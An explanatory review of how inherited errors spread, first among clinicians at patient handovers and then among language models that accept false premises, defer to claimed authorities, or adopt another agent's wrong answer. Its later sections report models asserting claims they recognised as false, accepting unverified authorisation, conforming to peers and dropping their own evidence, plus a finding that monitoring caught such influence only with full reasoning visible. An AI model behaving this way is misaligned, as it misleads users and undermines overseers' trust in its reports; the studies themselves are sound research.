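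Text that nobody copied can be unreliable too. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine emergency residents with what observers saw while shadowing them. The residents believed that the study was about how they used their time. The observers could confirm only 53% of the body systems that the residents recorded as examined. The unconfirmed examinations mostly concerned parts of the body unrelated to the complaint. Among patients with chest pain or breathlessness, observers failed to confirm 4 of 38 recorded heart or lung examinations but 22 of 26 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. This pattern is reassuring if the first impression is right, but if it is wrong, the record may list the affected part of the body as normal when nobody examined it.

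Doctors have reasons unrelated to diagnosis for filling in these sections. American insurers have long tied payment to documentation, and a surgeon in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (2026) defined a good note as one that "meets billing requirements; no more, no less". Software that drafts notes from the conversation with the patient may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) reports less carried-forward text in such notes but does not assess their accuracy.

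### Doubt left out of the record

Doctors often write down a diagnosis without saying how sure they are. Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021), in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, examined the records of 850 patients admitted to a London hospital in March 2019. Doctors below consultant grade had given a single working diagnosis for 420 of them, and 309 of those entries (74%) expressed no uncertainty. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because 83 of the 420 entries named only a symptom or a laboratory result, such as chest pain, which needs no qualifier. At least two thirds of the entries that named a specific condition still expressed no uncertainty. Doctors who listed several diagnoses expressed uncertainty much more often, in 80% of cases.

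Some of the bare entries were probably justified, since the patient's condition may have been obvious, but Chen and colleagues could not check them against the final diagnoses. None of the 420 entries used "definite" or "confirmed", so the next reader could not tell a settled diagnosis from a guess written without a question mark.

Doubts that clinicians voice can also go unrecorded. *Lost in transcription* (2025) found that notes from surgical ward rounds left out nearly a third of the discussion that mattered most for the patient's care, including diagnoses and plans for tests.

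Kshatri (2026), in *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, describes the effect of this at the handover from the emergency department to the ward. Emergency doctors need provisional diagnoses because they have to start treatment before all the results are in. The danger is that the ward receives "gastritis" instead of "epigastric pain, with a repeat blood test for heart damage needed if it returns". Kshatri recommends handing over the most likely diagnosis together with the main alternatives and the degree of uncertainty. The examples are Kshatri's own illustrations in a narrative review, and they do not show how often each failure happens.

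### Time pressure

Clinicians readily blame time pressure. A medical student in *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations* suspected panic attacks, felt there was no time to think of anything else and "just ploughed on with my one differential". Experiments only partly support this explanation. According to the review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, in one experiment with 42 physicians, those led to believe they were falling behind were less accurate, but two other studies did not find this effect. Interruptions did not affect diagnostic reasoning in the three experiments of *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*.

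Fast diagnoses are often right. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) timed 117 residents, who spent an average of 115 seconds on the cases they got right and 129 seconds on those they got wrong. This does not prove that speed is harmless, because people finish easy cases sooner. But a suggestion can sway people even when they are not rushed. In a laboratory version of the task, Hannah and Brooks gave people clear images, explicit rules and plenty of time, and a suggested answer still biased their judgements.

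Time pressure appears to matter more when checking requires looking something up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions, then searched the medical literature and answered again. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65% under low time pressure, but only from 31% to 41% under high time pressure. A hurried doctor may therefore reason adequately from the available facts but still accept an inherited error, because correcting it would require finding an old scan report or calling the previous team.

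### Responsibility for checking again

A receiving team may assume that the sender has already checked the diagnosis, while the sender expects the ward to check it. Kshatri argues that responsibility for reassessment must move with the patient, the information and the working diagnosis. Tests unfinished at transfer are a common weak point. The ward learns from "CT abdomen pending" that a scan result is coming, but not who will read it or what finding should change the plan. Structured handover programmes try to fill such gaps.

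Deferring to a leader can also make people feel less responsible. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) calls this displacement of responsibility and cites healthcare studies in which it kept people from acting. The paper also cites evidence that deferring frees professionals to concentrate on a single task, which would make it most tempting when they are overloaded. The residents whom Chopra and colleagues observed were overloaded when they covered for other teams, because their patient load roughly doubled and they had to answer questions about patients they barely knew.

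### How one finding can count three times

A short calculation shows how much certainty a copied finding can add. Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a certain disease, so that the odds are 1:1. A doctor then hears a heart murmur that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. This number is the finding's likelihood ratio, and multiplying by it updates the odds:

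odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The odds become 3:1, a probability of 75%. The doctor hands over the patient as "probably" having the disease. A second doctor starts from 75%, reads about the murmur in the notes and multiplies the odds by three again, and a third does the same.

| Clinician | Odds after counting the murmur again | Apparent probability | Probability the evidence supports |
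|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3:1 | 75% | 75% |
| Second | 9:1 | 90% | 75% |
| Third | 27:1 | 96% | 75% |

Nobody has learned anything new since the first examination. One in four such patients does not have the disease, but the third doctor believes the figure is only one in 28. The inflated estimate also reduces the effect of later evidence. A test result that is three times as common in people without the disease as in people with it should lower the probability from 75% to 50%, which would reopen the question. The third doctor's estimate falls only from 96% to 90%.

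Passing on a finding together with the stated confidence prevents the next doctor from counting that finding twice. If the first doctor writes "75% likely, up from 50% because of the murmur", the second doctor knows that the 75% already includes the murmur and updates only on new findings. If the note gives only "75%", the second doctor may discover the murmur and count it again. The 1-to-10 certainty rating that Chen and colleagues propose adding to admission notes has this weakness unless doctors also record their reasons. Recording the murmur without an estimate does no harm by itself, but the next doctor cannot tell whether the diagnosis rests on the murmur or on something else.

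Unlike rereading the note, listening to the chest again can provide new evidence. If a second doctor who doesn't expect a murmur also hears one, the first doctor is less likely to have misheard. The probability should then rise somewhat, but not by the full factor of three, because both doctors are hearing the same heart. The repeat examination adds even less if the second doctor hears the murmur partly because the notes mention it.

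### When deference is rational

Accepting a colleague's diagnosis makes sense when the colleague is more likely to be right than the receiving doctor, or saw something the receiving doctor can't. For example, a patient with a severe infection may arrive on the ward with normal blood pressure because the emergency team has given fluids. Kshatri warns that a ward doctor who knows only the current reading may underestimate the danger. In that case, the emergency team's judgement of how ill the patient was deserves more weight than a fresh examination.

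A correct suggestion can also help people notice real signs. *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* (2000) reports that students and experts often missed plainly visible features in photographs of patients. Both groups saw more of them when told the right diagnosis. It made them better at detecting the features, not just more willing to report them.

Whether suggestions help on average depends on how often they are right. If a share s of them is correct, and a correct one raises accuracy by G while a wrong one lowers it by L, they help when s × G is greater than (1 − s) × L. For the students in Meyer and colleagues' simulator, G was 2 percentage points and L was 65, so the family doctor would have had to be right about 97% of the time for the suggestions to help. On a harder case, a correct suggestion raises accuracy more, so the threshold is lower. Van den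 Berge and colleagues (2012) conclude that ignoring suggestions would be unwarranted, and that doctors should instead learn to recognise when one might be faulty.

### Handovers that break momentum

An incoming clinician may also be the first to notice a mistake. Astik and colleagues at Northwestern University studied hospital doctors who work seven-day stretches and then hand over their patients by telephone. AJMC's *Lower Diagnostic Error Rates Found Among Hospitalized Patients During Care Transitions* reports that the researchers sent each incoming doctor a questionnaire on the second day, asking whether any diagnosis had changed for one or two randomly chosen patients. Two physicians then reviewed each case in which a diagnosis had changed to decide whether the original was an error.

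Among 1,011 patients, 184 (18.2%) had a changed diagnosis and 59 (5.8%) had a change linked to an error. The other changes had explanations such as the illness progressing or the diagnosis becoming more precise. The team's conference abstract, *Leveraging care transitions to identify diagnostic errors in hospital medicine*, reports that 48 of the 59 errors caused no harm, ten caused some harm and one probably contributed to a death. Half of the causes the reviewers identified were information missed in the electronic record, which a new doctor reading the chart is well placed to find.

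These doctors worked under conditions that favour correction. They took over from colleagues in the same job, so rank was a smaller obstacle, and they became responsible for the patient for a week. The questionnaire may also have prompted some of them to reconsider the diagnosis. The reviewers examined only cases in which the incoming doctor reported a change, so the 5.8% leaves out every wrong diagnosis that the new doctor accepted. The study therefore shows that handovers can expose errors, but not what share of inherited errors they catch.

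## How often do language models accept a false premise?

In tests published in 2026, recent language models typically left between a fifth and a half of false premises unchallenged. The rate depends on the premise's subject, how firmly the user states it and what the researchers count as a challenge.

### How the tests work

Researchers write a request that contains a false or unsupported claim, and often pair it with a sound version to check whether the model can do the task when nothing is wrong. The score depends on whether the reply points out or corrects the claim, however helpful it otherwise seems.

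In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) applied this method to recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books. They had an AI model write a request that the available data could satisfy, then rewrite it with a single flaw. In one flawed request, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points. The recommending model can see the user's history and a description of some candidate books, but the description does not include type size. In a sound version, the user might ask for a genre that the description includes.

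A model that accepts the premise recommends a book and invents its type size. A better reply explains that the data do not include type sizes and offers to choose by other criteria. Each reply scores 0 or 1 for detecting the flaw. Replies that detect it can earn up to two points for identifying the cause and up to two more for handling it well. A separate score measures faithfulness to the data. A reply that invents a type size scores 0 for detection and also loses marks for faithfulness.

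The benchmark combines the first three scores into one:

overall score = D × 2LS / (L + S)

D is the share of flaws that the model detects. L is its average score for identifying the flaws it detects, and S is its average score for handling them, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, D was 0.596, L was 0.917 and S was 0.826, which gives a score of 0.52. If it had detected every flaw, with the same L and S, it would have scored 0.87, so most of the shortfall came from failing to notice flaws.

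Three AI models judged the replies. Two graduate students scored 500 of them by the same rules and agreed with the AI judges 82.6% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. D covers only flawed requests, so a model that objected to every request would score 100%. A full assessment would also measure how often models object to sound requests.

### Results on recent models

The 11 models that Chen, Wu and Chang tested detected 51.5% of the flaws on average. Two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 lowered the average, detecting 19.1% and 22.7%. The nine newer models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, performed similarly to each other, detecting between 53.8% and 60.0%.

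Newer models also invented far fewer facts. GPT-5.5 missed about 40% of the flaws, but 3.9% of its replies contained serious fabrications, compared with 53.7% for the smaller Llama model. All the models did worst on requests that left out necessary information. Some of those misses may be harmless, since a user who gives too little detail may prefer a sensible guess to a question.

Results for false presuppositions are similar. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and turned each into requests at five levels of insistence. For a claim such as "vitamin C cures colds", the mildest request would ask whether it does, and the most insistent would demand an article with citations showing that it does. An AI judge classified each reply as agreeing with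 the claim, disagreeing or neutral. If the claim was false, only disagreement counted as correct.

The models were current in December 2025 and included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. Even with reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. At the most insistent level, they failed to challenge 37–70%. The averages include neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, so some failures probably reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. A model that writes a one-sided article on demand may be following an instruction rather than relying on the claim, but the article misleads readers either way.

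Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points, and some of the improvement on false claims came from models disagreeing more often in general. The smaller of two Qwen 3 models rose from 54.7% to 67.2% accuracy on false claims but fell from 76.8% to 69.8% on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning included some doubt. In most of those cases, the model then made small errors while gathering support, built on them in later steps and gave the reader a confident answer that left out the doubt. This is much like diagnostic momentum within a single reply.

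Anthropic reports a higher success rate on its own test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model rejected 80.0% of false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%. Anthropic made the test harder than in earlier reports, so these figures don't measure progress since then. The questions also differ from those in the other benchmarks.

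The evidence for newer models is less direct. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) does not list a separate false-premise test. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is less sycophantic than earlier models and misstates the contents of files and messages less often. But the model accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A user's statement that "my manager has approved this" is also a premise, and acting on it when it is false can do more damage than answering a factual question wrongly.

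### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model may accept a false premise because it never learned the fact that contradicts it, or because it learned the fact and did not apply it. Access to a reference work would help in the first case but might not in the second.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) looked for unused knowledge in five small models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The test used 1,000 questions, half of them with a false presupposition, from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Wagner compared several signals that might separate the false-premise questions from the sound ones, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a signal rates a randomly chosen false-premise question as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

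| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its own answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| The model's reply when asked whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words of the question, without any model | 0.59 |
| The model's internal state after reading the question | 0.69–0.78 |

The models' confidence, measured as the probability they assigned to the words of their answers, was almost useless for detecting false premises. They answered questions with false premises as fluently as questions with sound ones. A developer who tells a model to stay silent when its confidence is low would therefore catch few false premises. Asking the models directly worked only a little better, and telling them to check premises made them challenge sound premises as well as false ones.

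The internal state is the set of numbers that a model computes as it reads. A simple statistical classifier, trained on labelled examples, could extract a moderately good warning from these numbers, but the models' answers did not reflect it. This suggests that the models had some relevant information and did not use it. They may still have lacked the specific fact needed to correct each question, since the classifier may have picked up on the type of question. On another benchmark, classification from the internal state scored 0.97 to 0.99, but classification from the words of the questions alone scored 0.87, so much of that success could have come from wording. All five models are small and old, and larger ones may use more of what they have learned.

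A model can also identify a claim as false and assert it anyway. Anthropic found this in Mythos 5.1 with a test that pressures a model to contradict its own stated beliefs. When the developer's instructions called for a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, the model noted in its reasoning that the claim was false, but wrote the text because it judged the request to be low in harm. More knowledge would not fix this, because the model had already identified the claim as false. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

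### Medical questions with a false claim

Researchers can test whether a model fails to use what it knows from its answers alone, by first asking the question without the false claim. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedMisBench* with 10,932 medical multiple-choice questions. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with one added sentence that supported a wrong option. In one example, a model changed its correct answer about treating a melanoma after they added an invented rule attributed to an authority.

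Across 11 versions of seven models, 51.5% of the correct answers became wrong. In 45.4% of cases the model switched to the option that the sentence supported, so most of the errors came from adopting the claim rather than from general confusion. Greater medical knowledge did not prevent these errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning set to high, had the best score on the original questions (83.5%) but changed 65.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning scored 81.3% and changed 36.1%.

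The loss was much smaller, at 18.7%, when the prompt contained a sentence supporting each option, including a true one for the right answer. Competing claims may protect a model as a differential diagnosis protects a clinician, by keeping alternatives in view. However, the true sentence also directly helped the model answer.

The 51.5% figure is probably somewhat too high. Clinicians and other medical reviewers who checked a sample judged the original answer still correct in 84.3% of cases. In some of the rest, changing the answer may have been reasonable. A few of the original correct answers must also have been lucky guesses.

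Even a hint with no medical content can mislead a model. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes an experiment in which Dietrich and colleagues gave ten models 400 questions in the style of radiology board exams. They added a confident statement in an expert's voice (authority), a suggestion that the more sophisticated answer was better (complexity), or a prominent but misleading fact (anchoring).

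| Prompt | Correct, text questions | Correct, questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Every question had four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the image questions, the models scored below 25% with every kind of hint. They must have been choosing particular wrong answers, which suggests that the words influenced their answers more than the images did.

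Patients can supply the false premise too. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had an AI model play patients who were convinced of a wrong diagnosis. These patients mentioned the facts that contradicted it but played them down. After three rounds of conversation, GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 82.3% when the patient had no preferred diagnosis. GPT-3.5's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than guessing.

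Zuo and colleagues also note that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief, and they take this as evidence of conformity. But each question had only three wrong options, so about a third of random errors would match too. The researchers had also picked the most plausible wrong option as the patient's belief, which would raise the share further. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, though all six models are now old and the more capable ones lost only 7 to 9 points.

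Newer models seem to be misled less by a doctor's mistaken reasoning. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The researchers gave each model a clinician's differential diagnosis and suggested next steps, and told it to do its own analysis. When the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than they did without the clinician's input. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning helped some models. GPT-5's drop shrank from 10.4 points without reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 with more reasoning.

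When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often. By the break-even formula used earlier for doctors, the list would need to be right only about 21% of the time to help on average, compared with 97% for the medical students in the simulator. But this comparison makes the models look better than they should, because some of the gain came from repeating a diagnosis the clinician already had, which adds little.

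The models also handled the clinician's next steps less reliably than the diagnosis. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the recommendations that expert raters considered potentially fatal, and GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 25.9%. Although the models might have made some of these recommendations without the clinician's input, a model can list the right diagnosis and still repeat a dangerous plan.

### Models compared with doctors

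Early comparisons suggested that models were more biased than doctors. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes a study in NEJM AI by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier. They had GPT-4 answer as 500 imaginary clinicians, each of whom saw two versions of ten short cases. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of replies when the case gave survival rates and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. This gap of 63 percentage points was larger than the 34-point gap in earlier studies of physicians. GPT-4 always mentioned pulmonary embolism when a case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it began with a history of chronic lung disease.

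GPT-4 accounted for how common a disease is better than doctors did, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect in the surgery case. But the doctors' figures came from separate experiments, and answers from 500 personas played by one model are not independent. Both models are also several generations old, so the study provides little evidence of how current models compare with doctors.

In a newer preprint, *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar gave the same cases to 22 models and 47 clinicians, some of them medical students. Each case had one most probable diagnosis, and half the versions added a detail that suggested a less likely one. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The expected answer is a common respiratory infection. The added detail is that he returned from Nigeria a week ago, which points to malaria.

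| Group | Chose the suggested diagnosis, without and with the detail | Correct, without and with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% → 27.8% | 86.3% → 54.6% |
| All 22 models | 1.4% → 84.9% | 90.9% → 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% → 59.4% | 99.1% → 39.0% |

Every model chose the suggested diagnosis more often than the clinicians did. But the details were true, so this experiment tests how heavily someone weighs a striking fact, which is closer to anchoring than to accepting a false premise. Some of the "errors" are also defensible, because malaria can kill quickly and a careful doctor would want to rule it out in this patient even if a virus were more likely.

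The size of the gap is also uncertain. Nadkarni and Omar switched off the models' reasoning so that all 22 would run in the same way, but reasoning had protected GPT-5 in Lopez and colleagues' experiment. The clinicians also saw only 21 of the 100 cases. On those 21, the detail raised the rate at which the three leading models chose the suggested diagnosis by 59 percentage points, compared with 26 for the clinicians. On all 100, the models' rate rose by 28 points, from 22.6% to 50.7%. Nobody knows how much the clinicians' rate would have risen on the other 79.

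### Does the source's authority matter?

Models follow a false claim more often when it seems to come from an authority. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, adding a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave a wrong answer. Seven of the eight models switched to a wrong answer on between 45% and 88% of these questions. The same wrong answer usually had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert and was "pretty sure". Among the five models with downloadable weights, tentative wording changed the fewest answers and the "verified" wording changed the most.

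A model that learned a museum's opening hours from old training data should update them when a reliable website gives new ones. But anyone can write the word "verified", and the model had no evidence that anyone had checked.

Kumar and Chopra then examined whether deferring to sources and agreeing with users are the same behaviour inside a model. They compared a model's internal numbers with and without the false note from a source, and took the average difference as a "source direction". They found a "user direction" in the same way. They could then remove either direction while the model was answering:

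h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the list of numbers at one point in the model and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The formula subtracts the part of h that lies along v. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and agreement with a wrong user by 41.6. Two other models showed the same pattern, while a fourth showed no clear separation.

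The two behaviours therefore overlap but are partly distinct, at least in three models. Training a model not to flatter its users may leave it just as ready to believe a search result or a message from another agent. However, "verified" expresses more certainty than "pretty sure", so some of the difference in how often models followed each note may come from the wording and not from who was speaking.

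Authority also had a strong effect in medicine. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, false claims attributed to a guideline, discharge note or standard procedure overturned 69.5% of correct answers, compared with an average of 51.5%. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) used questions from the same benchmark to compare a bare assertion of the wrong answer with invented evidence for it. Three reasoning models adopted the wrong answer 10 to 27 percentage points more often when it was merely asserted. The influence of a bare assertion was also disclosed less often. Monitoring reliably detected this influence only when it covered the model's full reasoning, which the leading companies do not release.

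A model that resists authority on one task may still give in on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception in Kumar and Chopra's experiment, since neither the source nor the user made it answer more trivia questions incorrectly. Yet the same model abandoned 65.0% of its correct medical answers after reading one false sentence.

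## What happens when one AI agent hands a finding to another?

An AI agent that can answer a question correctly on its own sometimes gets it wrong after reading another agent's message. Gong and colleagues measured how often this happens by keeping the receiving agent's evidence fixed and changing only the message, much as Meyer and colleagues changed only the family doctor's diagnosis in their simulator. In other experiments, claims pass through longer chains of agents, where an inherited view can weaken, strengthen or lose the conditions attached to it.

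### The same question with different messages

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, a sender wrote down its reasoning and answer to a question. A receiver then got the question, the evidence needed to answer it, and either the sender's message, a placeholder reading "N/A", or the message rewritten to reach a different conclusion. The 750 questions came from five public test sets. Questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages, DROP questions are about a single passage, and BIRD questions require writing a database query. The sender was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and its original messages contained only its own mistakes. The receivers were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

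Each receiver attempted every question, and receivers answered correctly on their own in 2,667 cases. The sender's message overrode 297 of those correct answers, or 11.1%. The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32% for Kimi K2.6 on database queries.

The 11.1% understates the effect of a wrong message because it includes the many cases where the sender was right. On the database questions, the sender was wrong 92 times. GPT-4o mini could answer 17 of those questions correctly on its own, but it got 11 of the 17 wrong after reading the message. In a separate experiment on HotpotQA, it got 17 of 64 wrong.

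Messages also corrected some wrong answers. Working alone, GPT-4o mini got 53 of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions wrong, but with the message it got 29 of those right. Gains and losses nearly cancelled out across all receivers with their own evidence and all test sets. The average effect of a message was a loss of 0.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 4.1 to a gain of 3.3.

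Gong and colleagues also ran the questions without the evidence. The table gives GPT-4o mini's average score out of 100 under each condition.

| Test set | Neither | Evidence only | Message only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 72.9 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| MuSiQue | 14.6 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 53.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.7 | 52.4 | 72.3 | 74.1 |
| DROP | 14.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| BIRD | 4.7 | 38.7 | 31.3 | 40.0 |

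They summarised the interaction between message and evidence in one number:

Γ = (message only − neither) − (both − evidence only)

For HotpotQA, Γ is (67.4 − 33.1) − (67.2 − 72.9), or 40.0 points. Γ was positive for every receiver on every test set, which means that a message improved scores less when the receiver had evidence. Γ also measures how much less evidence improved scores when the receiver had a message. On HotpotQA, evidence raised the score by 39.8 points without a message but lowered it by 0.2 points with one.

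Some of that loss is harmless, since evidence can't improve on a message that already contains the right answer. But half of the sender's HotpotQA answers were wrong. If the receiver had used its evidence on those questions as well as it did without a message, its score with both the message and the evidence should have been clearly higher than its score with only the message.

### Receivers follow the sender's conclusion

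Gong and colleagues audited 82 overrides, mostly on HotpotQA. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver gave the sender's specific wrong answer. Even if each question had only five plausible wrong answers, a receiver picking one at random would match the sender about 20% of the time.

The rewritten messages are stronger evidence that receivers follow the message's conclusion, because they change the conclusion while the receiver's evidence stays the same. On the 100 HotpotQA questions that the sender had answered correctly, the average score was 90.8 without a message, 96.0 with the original message and 57.0 with a version that argued for a wrong answer. The fall of 34 points is close to the 30-point fall among physicians in the simulator, but the tasks differ too much for the similarity to mean much. On the 100 questions that the sender had answered wrongly, the average score was 57.4 without a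 message, 37.0 with the original message and 66.7 with a version whose conclusion had been corrected.

Rewriting a conclusion also changed some of the reasoning around it. In a narrower test, the researchers edited only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 then abandoned about 12% of their correct answers on HotpotQA and 25% on MuSiQue. Kimi K2.6 rarely changed its answer, and the three receiving models together abandoned a correct answer on only one of 113 database questions. Changing only the answer can therefore mislead a receiving model, but the change misleads it more when the reasoning supports the new answer.

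Larger models seem better at resisting wrong answers from their peers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), when seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, small models adopted it 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for models with at least 27 billion parameters. But size does not remove the problem. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested conformed to other participants, mainly when the participants' answer was close to the model's own and hardly at all when it was far away. A competent sender's mistakes are likely to be close to the receiving model's own answer.

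A more accurate sender also reduces overrides, because it sends fewer wrong messages. When Gong and colleagues tested senders that were right between 37% and 85% of the time, the better ones caused fewer overrides, but receivers still gave up some correct answers.

### Attempts to protect the receiver

Gong and colleagues gave three receivers the same wrong messages with different descriptions of the sender, using 198 cases in which the receiver was right on its own. If receivers were deferring to a colleague, a less flattering description should have made them less likely to accept the wrong message.

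| How the prompt presented the message | Correct answers lost, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| No message | 2 |
| A teammate's draft | 30 |
| An unverified tool's draft | 27 |
| No source named | 34 |
| A teammate's draft, with an instruction that the evidence takes precedence | 27 |

None of the differences between the labels was statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Kumar and Chopra's finding that models follow a "verified source" more often than a user who is "pretty sure". But the notes in that experiment gave only an answer, whereas Gong and colleagues' sender also gave an argument. A label may matter less when the receiver has reasoning to read.

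Wrong messages also misled receivers that had answered before seeing them, the equivalent of a doctor who examines the patient before reading the sign-out. On all four question-answering sets, these receivers still benefited from correct messages and still gave up correct answers for wrong ones. The extra round of review did not cause these errors. When three receivers reviewed their HotpotQA answers with and without a wrong message, the message turned 47 answers from right to wrong and only 5 from wrong to right.

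Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce overrides for any of four models on HotpotQA, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 15% to 32%. On MuSiQue, Kimi K2.6 did better, but it still gave up 5 of 11 answers it would otherwise have got right. Reasoning worked much better against conflicts deliberately inserted into the messages, cutting DeepSeek-V3.2's override rate on HotpotQA from 45% to 9%. Tests that use only planted errors may therefore overstate how well reasoning protects against a sender's natural mistakes.

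A general warning that the message might contain errors helped a little. Receivers improved most when the prompt named the wrong answer and the evidence that contradicted it. A warning about an invented error did not help, so the benefit came from the specific information rather than from greater caution. Writing the useful warning requires already knowing where the mistake is, so this result is an upper limit rather than a ready defence.

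The remaining options were to hide the message from the receiver or to give the question to a different receiver that had not seen it. On database questions the sender had got wrong, hiding the message raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, and switching to another receiver added a further 10.9. On MuSiQue, the corresponding gains were 6.7 and 24.1 points. Much of the benefit of switching came from using a better model, since across eight replacements, accuracy without any message explained 77% of the variation in how much they recovered. However, GPT-4.1 mini was no better than GPT-4o mini on its own and still recovered 17.4 points on the database questions, so a second model of equal ability can also help.

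Hiding correct messages lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points, so a system needs a way to tell which to hide. Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect wrong messages. On the database questions, 92% of the messages it flagged were wrong, and it caught 61% of all the wrong ones. Sending the flagged questions to a different receiver without the message raised overall accuracy from 40.0% to 49.3%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where most messages were right, only 35% of the messages it flagged were wrong. A later section covers how accurate a detector must be to do more good than harm.

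Even a wrong message may be worth keeping. When Kimi K2.6 was the sender on MuSiQue, its wrong messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could answer alone but raised it by 19.1 on the others. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that some wrong answers came with steps another agent could use. Making an agent resist bad messages may also make it ignore good ones. According to the literature review in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hussain and Nielbo found this trade-off for most defences they tried on 23 models.

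### Citing the right evidence and following the message

Gong and colleagues read the step-by-step reasoning in 60 overrides by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 to check whether the receiver had looked at its own evidence before following a wrong message. In nearly all of them, the receiver cited relevant evidence and then gave the sender's wrong answer.

One question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. DeepSeek noted that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang". It then chose Wang "for consistency". Another question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa at football. Working alone, DeepSeek found a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010 and gave the later date. After reading a message that gave the year as 2005, it mentioned only the league win.

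More evidence would probably not have prevented these errors, because the receiver already had enough and had written some of it down. Requiring every answer to cite a source would not have caught them either. A check that catches them has to compare the conclusion with the evidence. The football case resembles LeBlanc's finding that a suggested diagnosis changes which signs people report.

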